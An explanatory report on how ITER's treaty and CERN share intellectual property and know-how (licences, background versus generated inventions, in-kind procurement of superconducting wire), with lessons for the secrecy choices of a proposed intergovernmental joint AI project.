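# Open intellectual property at ITER and CERN, and what secrecy would cost a joint AI project

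## What are ITER and CERN, and what can "open" mean in a joint project?

ITER and CERN are intergovernmental research organisations. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, and CERN operates particle accelerators near Geneva. Each has a founding treaty, a council of member governments and a machine that few countries could have paid for alone. Both treaties favour spreading the knowledge their projects produce. People who want governments to develop advanced AI together often cite these organisations, especially CERN, as examples to follow.

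### ITER

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in stars. ITER's reactor is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot, electrically charged gas (a plasma) away from the walls. The target, according to ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, is 500 megawatts of fusion power for 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. The reactor will not supply electricity to any grid. The members hope to build prototype power plants next that will do that. From ITER itself, each member gains knowledge and an industry with some practice in making the parts.

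Seven parties signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006, and the same seven are its members today, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Anyone else needs the unanimous consent of the ITER Council, the governing body that represents every member, to join. Switzerland, which takes part through the EU's arrangements, returned on 1 January 2026 after about five years away. The United Kingdom dropped out after Brexit, and ITER honours its existing contracts with British firms but signs no new ones.

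Europe, as host, bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost, and the other six members bear 9.1 percent each. Members make about nine-tenths of these contributions in kind, as finished components, services or staff instead of cash. Each member has set up a Domestic Agency, with its own staff and budget, to order its share from industry. For instance, Europe made ten of the 19 toroidal field coils, which are D-shaped magnets of some 300 tonnes each, and Japan made nine, according to ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025).

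The project is late. Its 2016 plan scheduled first plasma for 2025, but the Covid pandemic and faulty components made that date impossible to meet. In 2024 the organisation proposed a new schedule, under which research starts in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that gives ITER its fusion power, start in 2039. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* puts the delay to first operation at almost ten years. ITER (2024) puts the delay at about four years, because the 2025 milestone was only a brief low-energy test and the deuterium-tritium phase moved from 2035 to 2039. The four-year figure is the better measure of how much later members will get the results they are paying for.

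Since then the work has gone better. Barabaschi reported that by October 2025 the Council had signalled overall approval of the new schedule and of spending to the end of 2028, subject to approval by the members' governments. On 25 and 26 November 2026 the assembly crew lowered the seventh of nine large sections of the reactor's core into place. That puts the project about six months ahead of the new plan, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two sections are due in the first half of 2027.

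ITER's total cost is hard to establish. Voltgrid News puts it at €22 billion, citing the trade outlet NucNet. But *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports an October 2025 estimate by the European Court of Auditors that Europe's contribution alone would come to €25.8 billion. Europe's contribution cannot cost more than the whole project, so the two figures must count different things. The uncertainty comes largely from the in-kind system, in which members supply components and most of their governments have no duty to publish what those components actually cost them. Scaling up from Europe's 45.6 percent share is also unreliable, because each member pays its own factories' prices. The public figures allow little more precision than Physics World's "tens of billions of euros".

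### CERN

CERN is half a century older than ITER. After the Second World War, a group of scientists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments for a shared physics laboratory to help rebuild European science. Twelve states signed the CERN convention in 1953, and it entered into force in September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, all of them European except Israel. Estonia joined in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025. Other countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Ukraine, take part on lesser terms as associate members. Member states can also leave, as Yugoslavia did in 1961 and Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

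CERN's Member States pay towards the laboratory's capital and running costs. CERN does most of its own buying, while at ITER the Domestic Agencies do it. Each state sends two delegates to the CERN Council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says the Council decides by simple majority, and thinks this offers some protection against any one state dominating.

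The two organisations have treated Russia differently. Russia was only an observer at CERN, and the Council suspended that status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At ITER, Russia is a full member under the treaty and makes some of the machine's parts, so the project cannot easily drop it halfway through. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma in Brussels over relying on Russian expertise and technology.

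CERN's best-known machine is the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to detect the Higgs boson. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build it. CERN switched it off at the end of June 2026, after nearly 18 years, for an upgrade that should raise its luminosity (roughly, the rate at which it produces collisions) by up to ten times. *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade* (Boyle, 2026) says the new version will debut in 2030. So at the end of 2026, neither CERN's nor ITER's main machine is running.

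They also help each other. Under a March 2008 agreement, CERN shares with ITER its long experience in superconductivity, magnets and cryogenics (the engineering of very low temperatures).

### Patents, secrets and know-how

Intellectual property means legal rights over inventions, texts, designs and confidential information. These rights work in quite different ways, which matters when a project promises to share.

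A patent gives an inventor the right, usually for 20 years, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. Copyright covers the particular form of a text, drawing or piece of software, but anyone may use the ideas in it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its holder takes steps to keep confidential. The protection has no end date, but the holder has no claim against someone who works out the same thing independently. A licence is the owner's permission to use any of these, often for a fee and on conditions.

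Learning about something is therefore separate from being free to use it. Anyone can read a patent, but a firm that wants to build the invention before the patent expires needs a licence. A project could let its members read everything without letting them use any of it, and one could then fairly ask in what sense it was open.

Know-how is practical knowledge of how to make something work. It is often unpatented, and firms tend to keep it confidential. ITER's repairs illustrate what it involves. When inspectors found leaks in a thermal shield, one of the cooled metal screens inside the machine, engineers traced the leaks to corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes. They completely replaced the pipes, chose steel and welding material that resist corrosion better, and took two millimetres off the panels near the welds to remove leftover chloride. Barabaschi outlines the repair in a public conference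 paper, but a firm that has done the work knows much that the paper's readers do not, such as how the welds behave and which mistakes to avoid. Such know-how moves mostly with people and through work, so a treaty clause that grants "access" to it may provide less than it appears to.

### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread, and whether the supplier can keep people out. A public good is one that many people can use at once and that nobody can practically keep others from using, such as a published measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. A club good is one that many people can use at once but whose supplier can exclude outsiders, such as a subscription television channel.

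Knowledge is easy to share and doesn't run out, so the kind of good it is depends on the second test, whether people can be excluded from using it. Published knowledge is a public good, while the same knowledge behind a confidentiality agreement is a club good for as long as the agreement holds, though one serious leak can end that.

ITER tells its members that each pays for a portion of the project and receives all of the scientific results and intellectual property it generates. US ITER's *ITER Project March 2024* (2024), from the American Domestic Agency, also presents membership as full access to the technology and data for less than a tenth of the construction cost. This offer would not make sense for most goods, including the reactor itself, but it works for knowledge because all seven partners can have the whole of it.

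### Three ways of handling knowledge

A joint project has to decide what its members may know and what everybody else may know. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Arrangement | What a member gets | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Whatever the project releases | The same |
| Sharing among members | Everything the members have agreed to share | Only what the members choose to let out |
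| Need-to-know secrecy | What its own task requires | Little or nothing |

Open publication means releasing results to everyone, including non-members. Sharing among members means that every member has access to the knowledge, while the project controls what outsiders get. Under need-to-know secrecy, each person or member gets only the knowledge their task requires.

It is useful to distinguish a joint project's openness to outsiders from its openness inside. A project can keep everything secret from outsiders and still share everything internally. Need-to-know secrecy restricts sharing inside the project as well, and those restrictions can apply to different people. A project might limit each engineer to a single component but give every member government the complete file, or it might withhold the file from the governments too. Only the second arrangement is a serious loss for a state deciding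 whether to join.

In broad terms, CERN publishes to the world and ITER shares mainly among its members, though few organisations use one arrangement for everything. A membership incentive is anything a state gains by joining or staying that it would not get as an outsider. ITER's shared know-how can therefore be a membership incentive, but knowledge that CERN shares with everyone cannot, which undermines the common claim that both bodies use openness as a reward for joining.

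### A joint AI project

From here on, a "joint AI project" means a project to develop advanced AI that several governments fund and oversee together. People have proposed this for some years, often under the name "CERN for AI", but in some versions, including one that Chatham House discusses, the new body would study the safety of AI systems and leave companies to build them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the technical inputs to AI as data, algorithms and computing power, all of which require skilled people. Developers choose a design for the model, assemble the data, train the model on many specialised chips and then refine it. In a joint project, this work would produce a few distinct kinds of knowledge that members might want.

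The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can copy them as often as they like and, with enough suitable chips, run the model. The training recipe is the data, methods and engineering choices needed to produce a model, including a lot of know-how, such as which approaches failed. A state that has the recipe and the computing power can hope to build the next model itself. Research results are findings about how models learn and behave, including ways to test them or make them safer. A project could publish many of these results without releasing the weights or the recipe. It could also let members use the finished model over a network, as companies' customers do now, without sharing any of the knowledge behind it.

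There is a real case for secrecy in a joint AI project. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product, whereas someone who steals the drawings for one of ITER's magnets still has to find a factory that can wind it. Sastry and colleagues note more generally that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hence hard to control, while chips are physical objects that a government can keep from people. Every member with a full copy adds a place from which the weights or the training recipe could leak, so a designer worried about theft or misuse will be drawn to need-to-know secrecy.

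That choice disadvantages the members. A government that pays 9.1 percent of ITER's construction cost has a claim to all of the technology that ITER generates. A government that paid the same share of a joint AI project under need-to-know secrecy would learn only what its own part of the work taught it and would have to trust the project about the rest. Governments would have less reason to join if they couldn't learn how the AI is made.

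## What does the ITER Agreement oblige its members to share?

ITER's founding treaty gives each member a narrower claim on the others' technology than ITER tends to suggest. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives members free use, for public research, of what anyone invents for ITER and of older patents that suppliers built into the machine. For commercial use they may have to pay, and they have no firm right to the trade secrets that companies brought with them. In May 2026, an ITER speaker told a fusion school in Trieste that the seven members share all intellectual property, according to slides from ICTP (2026), the physics institute that co-hosted the school.

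### Article 10 and its definitions

Article 10 of the Agreement requires the ITER Organization (the body that runs the site in France) and the members to support the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate. An Annex on Information and Intellectual Property supplies the detail. The word "appropriate" leaves room for many exceptions. The rules apply equally to every member, so Europe has no better claim to an invention than India, although Europe pays five times as much towards construction.

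One part of Article 10 benefits outsiders by requiring the ITER Organization to publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after a reasonable delay in which the owners can apply for patents. The organization already releases some internal documents as ITER technical reports, which anyone can read. Moscatelli (2025), in *Technology Transfer*, counted 13 of them, including a handbook on vacuum systems and the research plan. Their licence lets people copy them with credit, but not sell them or publish altered versions. A country outside ITER can therefore expect to read about the plasma experiments, but it has no comparable right to the technology.

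The Annex separates "information" from "intellectual property". Information covers published data, drawings, reports and similar material, which each member may translate, copy and distribute for non-commercial purposes. Intellectual property covers patents, copyright and the like. It also covers know-how and trade secrets, but only if the owner has kept them confidential and someone has documented them. Undocumented experience, which probably includes much of what a factory learns from making a 300-tonne magnet, falls outside the definition, so no member can demand it under the Annex.

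The Agreement divides intellectual property into background and generated. Background intellectual property predates the Agreement or arose outside its scope. Even a patent from 2025 is background if a firm made the invention in other work and then used it in an ITER component. Generated intellectual property is what a member, its contractors or the ITER Organization create, or acquire with full ownership, while carrying out the project. A member's rights can be much weaker over background than over generated intellectual property.

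### Inventions made for the project

A Domestic Agency or contractor that makes an invention for ITER may own it in every country, and the other members get licences to it. National law determines how a government and its firms divide the rights. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, the licence terms vary in strictness by use, and the Annex distinguishes three uses.

| Use of a generated invention | What the owner owes the other members | Price | Annex |
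|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly sponsored fusion research | An irrevocable, non-exclusive licence | Free | 4.1.2 |
| Commercial fusion | A non-exclusive licence on terms no worse than other licensees get; the owner can revoke it only if the licensee breaks the contract | Negotiable | 4.1.3 |
| Any other field | Nothing, though the Annex encourages commercial deals | Negotiable | 4.1.4 |

"Non-exclusive" means the owner can also license the same invention to others. For both kinds of fusion use, a member can pass its rights to users within its own territory, such as a national laboratory or a domestic manufacturer.

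The research licence is generous enough that a government that pays for a prototype power plant after ITER could probably use every generated invention in it without charge. However, the Annex does not define "publicly sponsored", so a prototype that a private company builds with a public subsidy might or might not qualify. This ambiguity matters more now than in 2006 because private companies have become a serious part of fusion.

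The commercial right works like a promise to match the best price any other customer gets, so it has little force if the owner has never licensed the invention. It does not entitle members to a better price than outsiders, but the owner may not refuse them a licence on those terms. A company from a non-member country has no such guarantee. This protection is still an incentive for membership, and quite a valuable one if the invention is hard to design around.

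The ITER Organization owns whatever its own staff invent and licenses it to the members on nearly the same terms. Any royalties go towards running the project.

Outside fusion, members mostly look after their own industry. In a session shared with Moscatelli in April 2025, Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, presented a programme that finds non-fusion markets for technology its contractors have developed. One firm, Operview, is adapting a remote vision system from ITER so that people can operate tractors and excavators remotely. Fusion for Energy says the programme's aim is European innovation and competitiveness. A Korean or Indian tractor maker could ask to license an invention of this kind, but the owner could refuse.

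### Older patents and trade secrets

ITER's suppliers keep ownership of the technology they bring to the project. What they must share depends on whether it is confidential.

If a firm builds an invention it has already patented into a component, and ITER needs that invention to construct, operate or repair the machine, the other members get a free and irrevocable licence to use it for public fusion research, much as they do for generated inventions. They may pass the licence on to their universities and research institutes. The ITER Council can also declare background technology necessary before it is purchased, with the same effect.

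The Annex excludes know-how and trade secrets from this licence. Only the ITER Organization may use them for free, and only to build, run, maintain and repair its own machine or to satisfy safety and quality regulators. The material must be clearly marked as confidential and transferred under a confidentiality arrangement. If the Organization misuses it, it pays the damages.

If another member wants the secret for its public research programme, the member that supplied the component must use its "best efforts" either to grant a commercial licence or to sell the same item. A hypothetical Japanese company might insulate its magnet coils with a resin whose recipe it keeps secret. ITER can obtain whatever it needs to repair the coils, but an Indian laboratory that wants to make such coils itself has no right to the recipe. The company can offer to sell it finished coils instead, which would leave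 India without the knowledge to make them. For commercial fusion, the supplying member must likewise use its best efforts either to offer the component on reasonable terms or to license the technology. For a state that joins to build up its own industry, this lack of a right to the technology is the largest gap in the Agreement.

Governments probably accepted the gap because firms with valuable secrets might refuse to bid for ITER work, or charge much more, if they had to give their methods to competitors in six other economies.

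The exception gives firms a reason to label everything as background. ITER's main defence is to make a firm declare its background before a Domestic Agency awards it a contract, as Grammatico, then a legal adviser at ITER, explained in *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (2013). The firm can change the declaration later only with a justification that ITER accepts, and it cannot decide partway through the contract that its reports are proprietary. On the form, ITER's *Declaration of background intellectual property* (2024), the firm states whether the project needs each item, who owns it and what licences already exist, including their royalties and expiry dates.

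The treaty binds governments, so the duties reach companies through contracts. A contract template from Fusion for Energy, for example, obliges the contractor to license its background intellectual property to the ITER Organization and the members on request, under the conditions in the Annex. This seems sensible, but it relies on companies to describe their own secrets honestly. An outsider would struggle to tell a manufacturer's earlier experience from what it learned through ITER-funded work.

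### Export controls, outsiders and disputes

National export controls override the duty to share. Under Article 20 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, nothing in the Agreement requires a member to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its own export control laws. Each member writes those laws and can tighten them at any time, so a government could reduce what it must share with its partners without breaking the treaty. The other members would have a right to consultation but no obvious remedy. The same article allows members to use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes and forbids them to pass it to anyone for use in nuclear weapons.

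Members may also license generated inventions to companies from non-member countries only under rules that the Council adopts unanimously, which gives each of the seven members a veto over how far the technology can spread. The Annex places no such restriction on background technology, so a firm that licensed its older patents around the world before ITER can continue to do so.

ITER may still cooperate with other international organisations and with institutions in non-member countries if the Council approves unanimously. Moscatelli put the number of cooperation agreements at 186 by December 2024, up from 109 a year earlier. About three-quarters of those 109 were with universities and national laboratories.

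Enforcement is weak. If one member believes another is withholding an invention, the two must consult. Either can then ask the chair of the Council to mediate, within a fixed timetable of about three months. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. No court can order a member to grant a licence, so the system depends on the members' need to keep working together on a machine that none of them can finish alone.

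### A Korean clamping jig

A jig, or clamping frame, invented by Hyun-Kook Shin of the Korean Domestic Agency shows how the rules fit together. ITER's magnets need direct current, which converters produce from the grid's alternating current. Korea is responsible for 46.8 percent of these converters and China for 53.2 percent, according to ITER (2025). Inside each converter, workers have to fix thyristors, which are semiconductor switches, to a busbar, a metal bar that carries the current. This used to take three people, but ITER reports that one person can do it more quickly with Shin's jig.

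The patent *A Stack Mount Jig* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2016) lists nine inventors, including Shin. The jig's front and rear halves press on opposite sides of the busbar. Each half has a groove that holds a thyristor, and turning a shaft draws the halves together.

Shin invented the jig while working on ITER's converters, so it counts as generated intellectual property. The Korean side may own it, but Korea has to notify the other members and the ITER Organization, give them details, and tell them about any patent it seeks. The jig also has an entry in ITER's intellectual property database. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) says the database holds declarations of background and generated intellectual property, along with publications and licences. Domestic Agencies and contractors enter their intellectual property, and other members can then ask for a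 licence.

China was the obvious customer for the jig. If the Chinese Domestic Agency had wanted it for its own ITER converters, Korea would have had to license it free of charge, because ITER is a publicly sponsored fusion programme, and the agency could have passed the licence on to its factory. A Chinese company that wanted to use the jig for a commercial fusion plant might have to pay, though on terms no worse than other licensees got. If the company wanted it for converters in an aluminium smelter, the Korean owner could refuse. Smelters and similar plants are probably the larger market, since very few factories build converters for fusion.

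The value of a licence is limited because it matters only where a patent is in force, and a Korean patent has no effect in China. If the owners patented the jig only in Korea, a factory in China could copy it from the published description without asking anybody, and so could one in Brazil, which is not an ITER member. The Annex partly addresses this by requiring a member that decides not to seek protection in some country to inform the ITER Organization, which may then apply for protection itself. Even so, ITER membership may add little for a simple device that anyone can understand from the patent. It should add more where the invention comes with unpublished drawings, test results and other documents.

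ITER does not report whether China or anyone else took a licence for the jig. China had delivered all of its converters by the end of 2024, so it no longer needs the jig for its share of ITER.

The overall figures are sparse too. ITER reported 33 records in the database and said the pace was accelerating, on an undated page written after the jig received its patent. Some of those records may be background declarations, publications or licences, so the number of inventions could be well below 33. ITER gives no count of licences.

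Thirty-three is a small number next to the more than 3,000 design and manufacturing contracts that the six members other than Europe had placed for ITER by the end of 2024, going by the totals in ITER's annual report. The two figures come from different years, but the gap is still large. Most of the contracts may have involved careful work with known methods and produced little that anyone could patent. Companies may also have failed to declare what they found, either to protect it or because they did not know they had to. Kijung Jung, as head of the Korean Domestic Agency, told ITER that the framework "may be very unfamiliar" to staff and suppliers. Korea appointed an officer for the subject and trained its suppliers, and the agency's host institute offered inventors compensation. ITER highlights four patents from Korea, which suggests that such efforts help. On this evidence, the formal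 system of declarations probably records only a small part of what members learn from the project.

### What leaving changes

Any member except Euratom, the host, may give notice of withdrawal once the Agreement has been in force for ten years. It took effect in October 2007, so these members have been able to give notice since October 2017. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so a state that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027. The Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member.

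A state that leaves still owes its full contribution to the construction cost. If it leaves once ITER is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of decommissioning the plant.

In return, a member that leaves keeps its licences. Under Article 9 of the Annex, the members' rights and obligations over intellectual property survive both a withdrawal and the end of the Agreement. The former member must therefore also go on licensing the inventions it made for ITER to the remaining members. It is less clear whether it can still request licences to inventions that other members declared before it left. The wording can support such a right, but it specifically mentions only licences already granted, and any unresolved questions go to the Council. A government would therefore be safer obtaining its licences before giving notice.

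Shared technology is therefore a better reason to join ITER than to stay in it. A state that left in the early 2030s, after the factories had finished most of their work, would keep the rights it had acquired during construction. It could also read the experimental results, because Article 10 requires the ITER Organization to publish them. The state would presumably stop paying its share of the operating costs, since Article 26, on withdrawal, does not mention a continuing share.

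A member that left ITER would still lose access to inventions the others made afterward, except on whatever terms outsiders could get. Its engineers would also miss the years in which ITER's staff learn to handle tritium and maintain a radioactive machine by remote control, experience the members will need for their power plants.

It would also give up its vote, and with it a veto over how long ITER can run its most important experiments. The Agreement runs for 35 years, to October 2042, with up to the last five years reserved for shutting the machine down. Under the current schedule, the deuterium-tritium experiments begin only in 2039, so the members will almost certainly want an extension. The Council can extend the Agreement by up to ten years in total, but the decision must be unanimous and made no later than October 2036.

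### What private fusion firms can get

When the members signed the Agreement, they expected governments to develop fusion power and companies to supply the parts. ITER assumed for years that it would build the machine first and share the knowledge afterwards, as its head of communications, Laban Coblentz, recalled in Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026). Delays made that plan hard to defend, especially once private companies began designing their own fusion machines. In November 2023, the Council asked ITER to work with these companies.

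Ahead of a workshop in May 2024, Coblentz told Science|Business, "We've never done such a thing before." About 50 chief executives and senior scientists from fusion start-ups attended, along with suppliers and public laboratories, and ITER started a formal programme that November, according to *Launch of the Private Sector Fusion Engagement project* (Coblentz, 2024).

ITER's main offer to private companies is access to its technical documents. According to ITER's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*, a company must be based in a member country and sign a user agreement, among other requirements. ITER checks the requested documents against export controls and the intellectual property of others. Alain Bécoulet, a senior ITER scientist, told Fusion Energy Insights that a member should also nominate the company, because ITER likes to keep the Domestic Agencies "in the loop". A company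 based only in Britain, which no longer takes part in ITER, does not qualify.

Take-up has been fast. In April 2025, ITER was processing 600 documents for 14 companies, according to ITER's *IBF 25 Private Sector Perspectives* (2025). A year later it had shared more than 10,000. If Computer Weekly's *Fusion and AI* is right that ITER holds over a million documents, this is about one percent of the archive at most. The percentage is a poor measure of the value of what ITER has shared, because a large engineering archive must contain many documents that no start-up would want.

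The United States runs a separate channel for documents that its own Domestic Agency produced. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accessing ITER Information* restricts this channel to American entities and excludes drafts and any material containing proprietary information that a supplier declared as background. Anyone who wants that material has to ask the owner. For export-controlled information, a company officer must sign a transfer agreement. A company licensed to do business in the United States counts as American, so a foreign firm with an American subsidiary could presumably use this channel even if its home country had never joined ITER, although export controls would still apply.

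Companies can also take part in some of the scientific work. ITER's members coordinate their tokamak research through groups of experts. According to ITER, the committee responsible for the legal framework invited a private company to join for the first time in April 2025, on the same basis as publicly funded institutes. Two companies have since completed the formalities: Commonwealth Fusion Systems of the United States and ENN of China. ITER has a cooperation agreement with a third company, TAE Technologies, mainly on neutral beams, which heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it. ITER also draws on TAE's technical progress under this agreement.

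Designers will have some questions that documents don't cover. According to ITER's *Knowledge dissemination*, David Weisberg of the American company General Atomics said after the 2024 workshop that ITER's experts would be "a valuable resource" for educating the next generation of developers. ITER now arranges consultations and site visits, but access can be slow. Fusion Energy Insights advises companies, especially small ones, not to let their own development depend on that access.

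ITER has made some of its work available to everyone. In late 2025 it made two software packages open source, one for modelling plasmas and one for simulating the system that controls them. It owned the code its staff had written, but needed the agreement of everyone whose background technology was in the packages before it could release them. It is also publishing an engineering handbook on how it designed the plant and what went wrong, and expects to finish releasing the chapters by the end of 2026. A company in Britain or Brazil can download the software and the handbook even if its government pays nothing towards ITER.

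## How does building ITER's parts in many countries spread know-how, and at what cost?

Members probably learn more from making ITER's parts than from each other's licences. A firm that wins an order for a magnet or a section of the reactor's wall has to work out how to make it, and most of what it learns stays with its staff. Several members wanted this experience, so they split some components among as many as six members. This worked well for the superconducting wire in ITER's magnets, but much less well where parts from different countries had to fit together. For most of the project's first decade, nobody at the centre had enough authority to fix the problems.

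### From an allocation to a finished part

In 2006 the negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages of components and assigned most of them to one or more members. Their final report, included in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), lists each member's "capabilities and priorities" among the considerations. A member could therefore get work because it wanted to learn a technology, even if its industry had little experience of it. The Council can change the allocation if the members concerned agree. Korea's share of the power converters, for instance, rose from 38 percent in the 2006 plan to 46.8 percent now.

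For each package, the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agency sign a procurement arrangement that sets the part's technical requirements, schedule, quality checks and value. The agency then invites bids and chooses a firm, and ITER staff help to evaluate the bidders. The firm works out how to make the part, shows that its method works and starts production under inspection. When the ITER Organization accepts the finished part, it normally becomes the owner.

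ITER gives some firms complete drawings to build from. More often, manufacturers must meet common quality standards but can use whatever techniques they like, according to The Engineer's *Bringing together the elements of fusion*. These firms have to do a good deal of development themselves, which is how they acquire most of their know-how.

ITER says one purpose of in-kind contributions is to prepare each member's scientists and industry to build a prototype power plant. Collecting cash and buying every part from the best bidder would have been simpler, but a few established firms would probably have won most of the advanced work, and some members would have paid for a reactor without learning to make any of it.

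### Credit and overruns

The same magnet might cost far more to make in Germany than in China, so ITER credits members with the value it assigns to each part, not with what they spend. It measures that value in ITER Units of Account, a currency invented for this purpose in 1989. One unit equals 1,000 US dollars at 1989 prices. Under the 2006 cost-sharing plan, each member except Europe owes about 325,000 units for construction.

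The cable for the toroidal field coils, the large D-shaped magnets, was worth 215,000 units. Korea took on a fifth of the cable and earned about 43,000 units, or 13 percent of everything it owed. It would have received the same credit however much its factories spent.

The member that makes a part pays for any cost overrun, because each member promised to deliver its components whatever they ended up costing (European Commission, *The ITER Project Status*, 2017). If a Domestic Agency can't deliver, it has to agree a recovery plan with ITER's Director-General or pay for ITER to get the part made some other way.

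Fixed credits give members a strong reason to control their costs. They also give a member a reason to pick the cheaper of two designs even when it makes it harder to build the neighbouring part, which another member is paying for.

### Six members, eight wire makers

The toroidal field coils use wire made of niobium-tin, a brittle compound that conducts electricity without resistance at very low temperatures. Before ITER, the world made no more than about 15 tonnes of it a year. Europe's share of the ITER order alone required about 20 tonnes a year, according to *European superconductors for ITER Magnets* (2021).

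A wire maker starts with a billet, a thick cylinder of copper, niobium and tin, and draws it into strands less than a millimetre across. A cabling firm twists 900 of these strands together with 522 copper ones. In the last stage, called jacketing, workers weld steel tubes end to end into a pipe about 760 metres long, pull the cable through it with a rope, squeeze the pipe tight around the cable and wind the result onto a spool. Jacketing needs a production line 800 to 1,000 metres long.

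Six of the seven members did this work. The table takes the final shares from ITER's *The end of a nine-year journey* (2017), and the suppliers and sites from *Challenges and status of ITER conductor production* (2014) by Arnaud Devred, who ran ITER's superconductor section, and colleagues.

| Member | Share of the cable | Wire makers | Jacketing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.5% | Western Superconducting Technology (new to the business) | Hefei |
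| Europe | 20.2% | Bruker; Oxford Superconducting Technology | Near Chivasso, Italy |
| Japan | 25% | Hitachi; Jastec | Kitakyushu |
| Korea | 20.2% | Kiswire Advanced Technology (new to the business) | Used Europe's line |
| Russia | 19.3% | Chepetsky Mechanical Plant (new to the business) | Protvino |
| United States | 8% | Luvata; Oxford Superconducting Technology | Tallahassee, Florida |

World output rose quickly. The eight suppliers together made more than 100 tonnes in each of 2011 and 2012, according to *Toroidal field coils* (Dulon, 2013). Devred told Dulon that the price had fallen but gave no figures.

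China, Korea and Russia each set up a supplier for ITER that was new to the business. Korea's, Kiswire, began production in 2009 and finished its share in four years, according to Cold Facts' *ITER Korea strand production* (2013). It then won an order for wire for the central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the machine. Japan was responsible for that magnet's cable and could have bought from three experienced wire makers of its own, so the order is better evidence of learning than any statement by ITER or the Korean government.

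ITER's 500 tonnes of Nb3Sn strand came from eight suppliers, though on paper two or three good ones would have been enough. *Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production* (Vostner, Jewell, Pong and colleagues, 2017) reports that the fastest suppliers reached 3.5 tonnes a month. At that rate, two of them could have made all the strand in about six years, and the actual work took seven. With so few suppliers, however, a failure at one would have been serious.

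The extra suppliers made more work. The six Domestic Agencies took 19 months to sign their procurement arrangements, according to ITER. Each type of wire had to pass a test in a full-size cable, and each test took about three months to prepare and run. Four of the five jacketing lines in the table were built for ITER, though one or two might have been enough. Devred wrote in ITER's *Team work celebrated at last Conductor Meeting* that the hardest part was getting six agencies and eight suppliers to follow the same quality checks.

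No public estimate exists of what fewer suppliers would have charged, but the sums are fairly small. ITER puts the market value of the finished cable at €350 million. Even if splitting the order had doubled the price, which seems unlikely, the extra would have been about €175 million, a little over one percent of the €13 billion that ITER once estimated for building the whole machine. In return, three countries gained an industry they had not had before, and the wire was ready on time.

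### What stayed in the factory

The other members did not automatically learn what each wire maker learned. ITER specified how the wire had to perform and left the design and production process to the supplier. Four suppliers used a method in which the tin comes from bronze, and the other four put purer tin inside the billet. Wire made by the second method generally carried more current in the same test. A Japanese bronze specialist could not have taken over the Korean process just by reading ITER's specification.

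By early 2014, ITER had collected a great deal of production data, including about 27,000 measurements of how much current the wire could carry. But the database kept each supplier's data strictly confidential. Vostner and colleagues name the eight suppliers but label their production results only with letters. A competitor can learn from the paper what yields are possible, but not which firm achieved them or exactly how.

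Some of the lessons would be hard to license anyway. One supplier, "Supplier E", kept getting more usable wire from each billet because its staff became better at preparing the metal for drawing. At "Supplier C", the manufacturing process had not changed, but wires suddenly began to break more often, mainly because the factory floor had been rearranged. An engineer who had been through this would know to be careful when moving equipment, but probably no one would write that down and declare it as intellectual property.

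Some know-how did spread among the agencies and their suppliers. From 2008, ITER brought them together twice a year to compare manufacturing problems and test results, which Devred described as a chance to benefit from each other's experience. Suppliers probably shared solutions to common problems but kept quiet about whatever gave them an advantage over competitors.

Building parts in many countries can spread know-how unevenly. India is the only ITER member that makes no part of the magnets, so the project gave its firms no practice in making them. India has the same licence rights as the other members, but a licence to a wire design is much less useful to a country with no experienced wire maker. It did gain experience from other parts of the project, such as building the cryostat, the huge vacuum container around the reactor.

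Countries can also lose the know-how. Mergers and closures since the ITER order have reduced the superconductor industry's capacity and capabilities, according to *Business models to assure availability of advanced superconductors for the accelerator sector* (2023). The niobium-tin wire for the upgrade of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a much smaller order, came from a single manufacturer. A government that built up a supplier for ITER may need to find it other customers, or pay to keep it going, to have those skills for building a power plant in the 2040s.

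### The vacuum vessel

The 2006 plan had four ITER members make parts of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma. The vessel consists of nine sectors, which workers have to join into one almost perfectly symmetrical ring. The plan gave 80 percent of the main vessel to Europe and 20 percent to Korea, which meant seven sectors for Europe and two for Korea. India got the shielding inside the vessel's walls, and Russia and Korea shared the ports, the openings through which heating systems and instruments reach the plasma.

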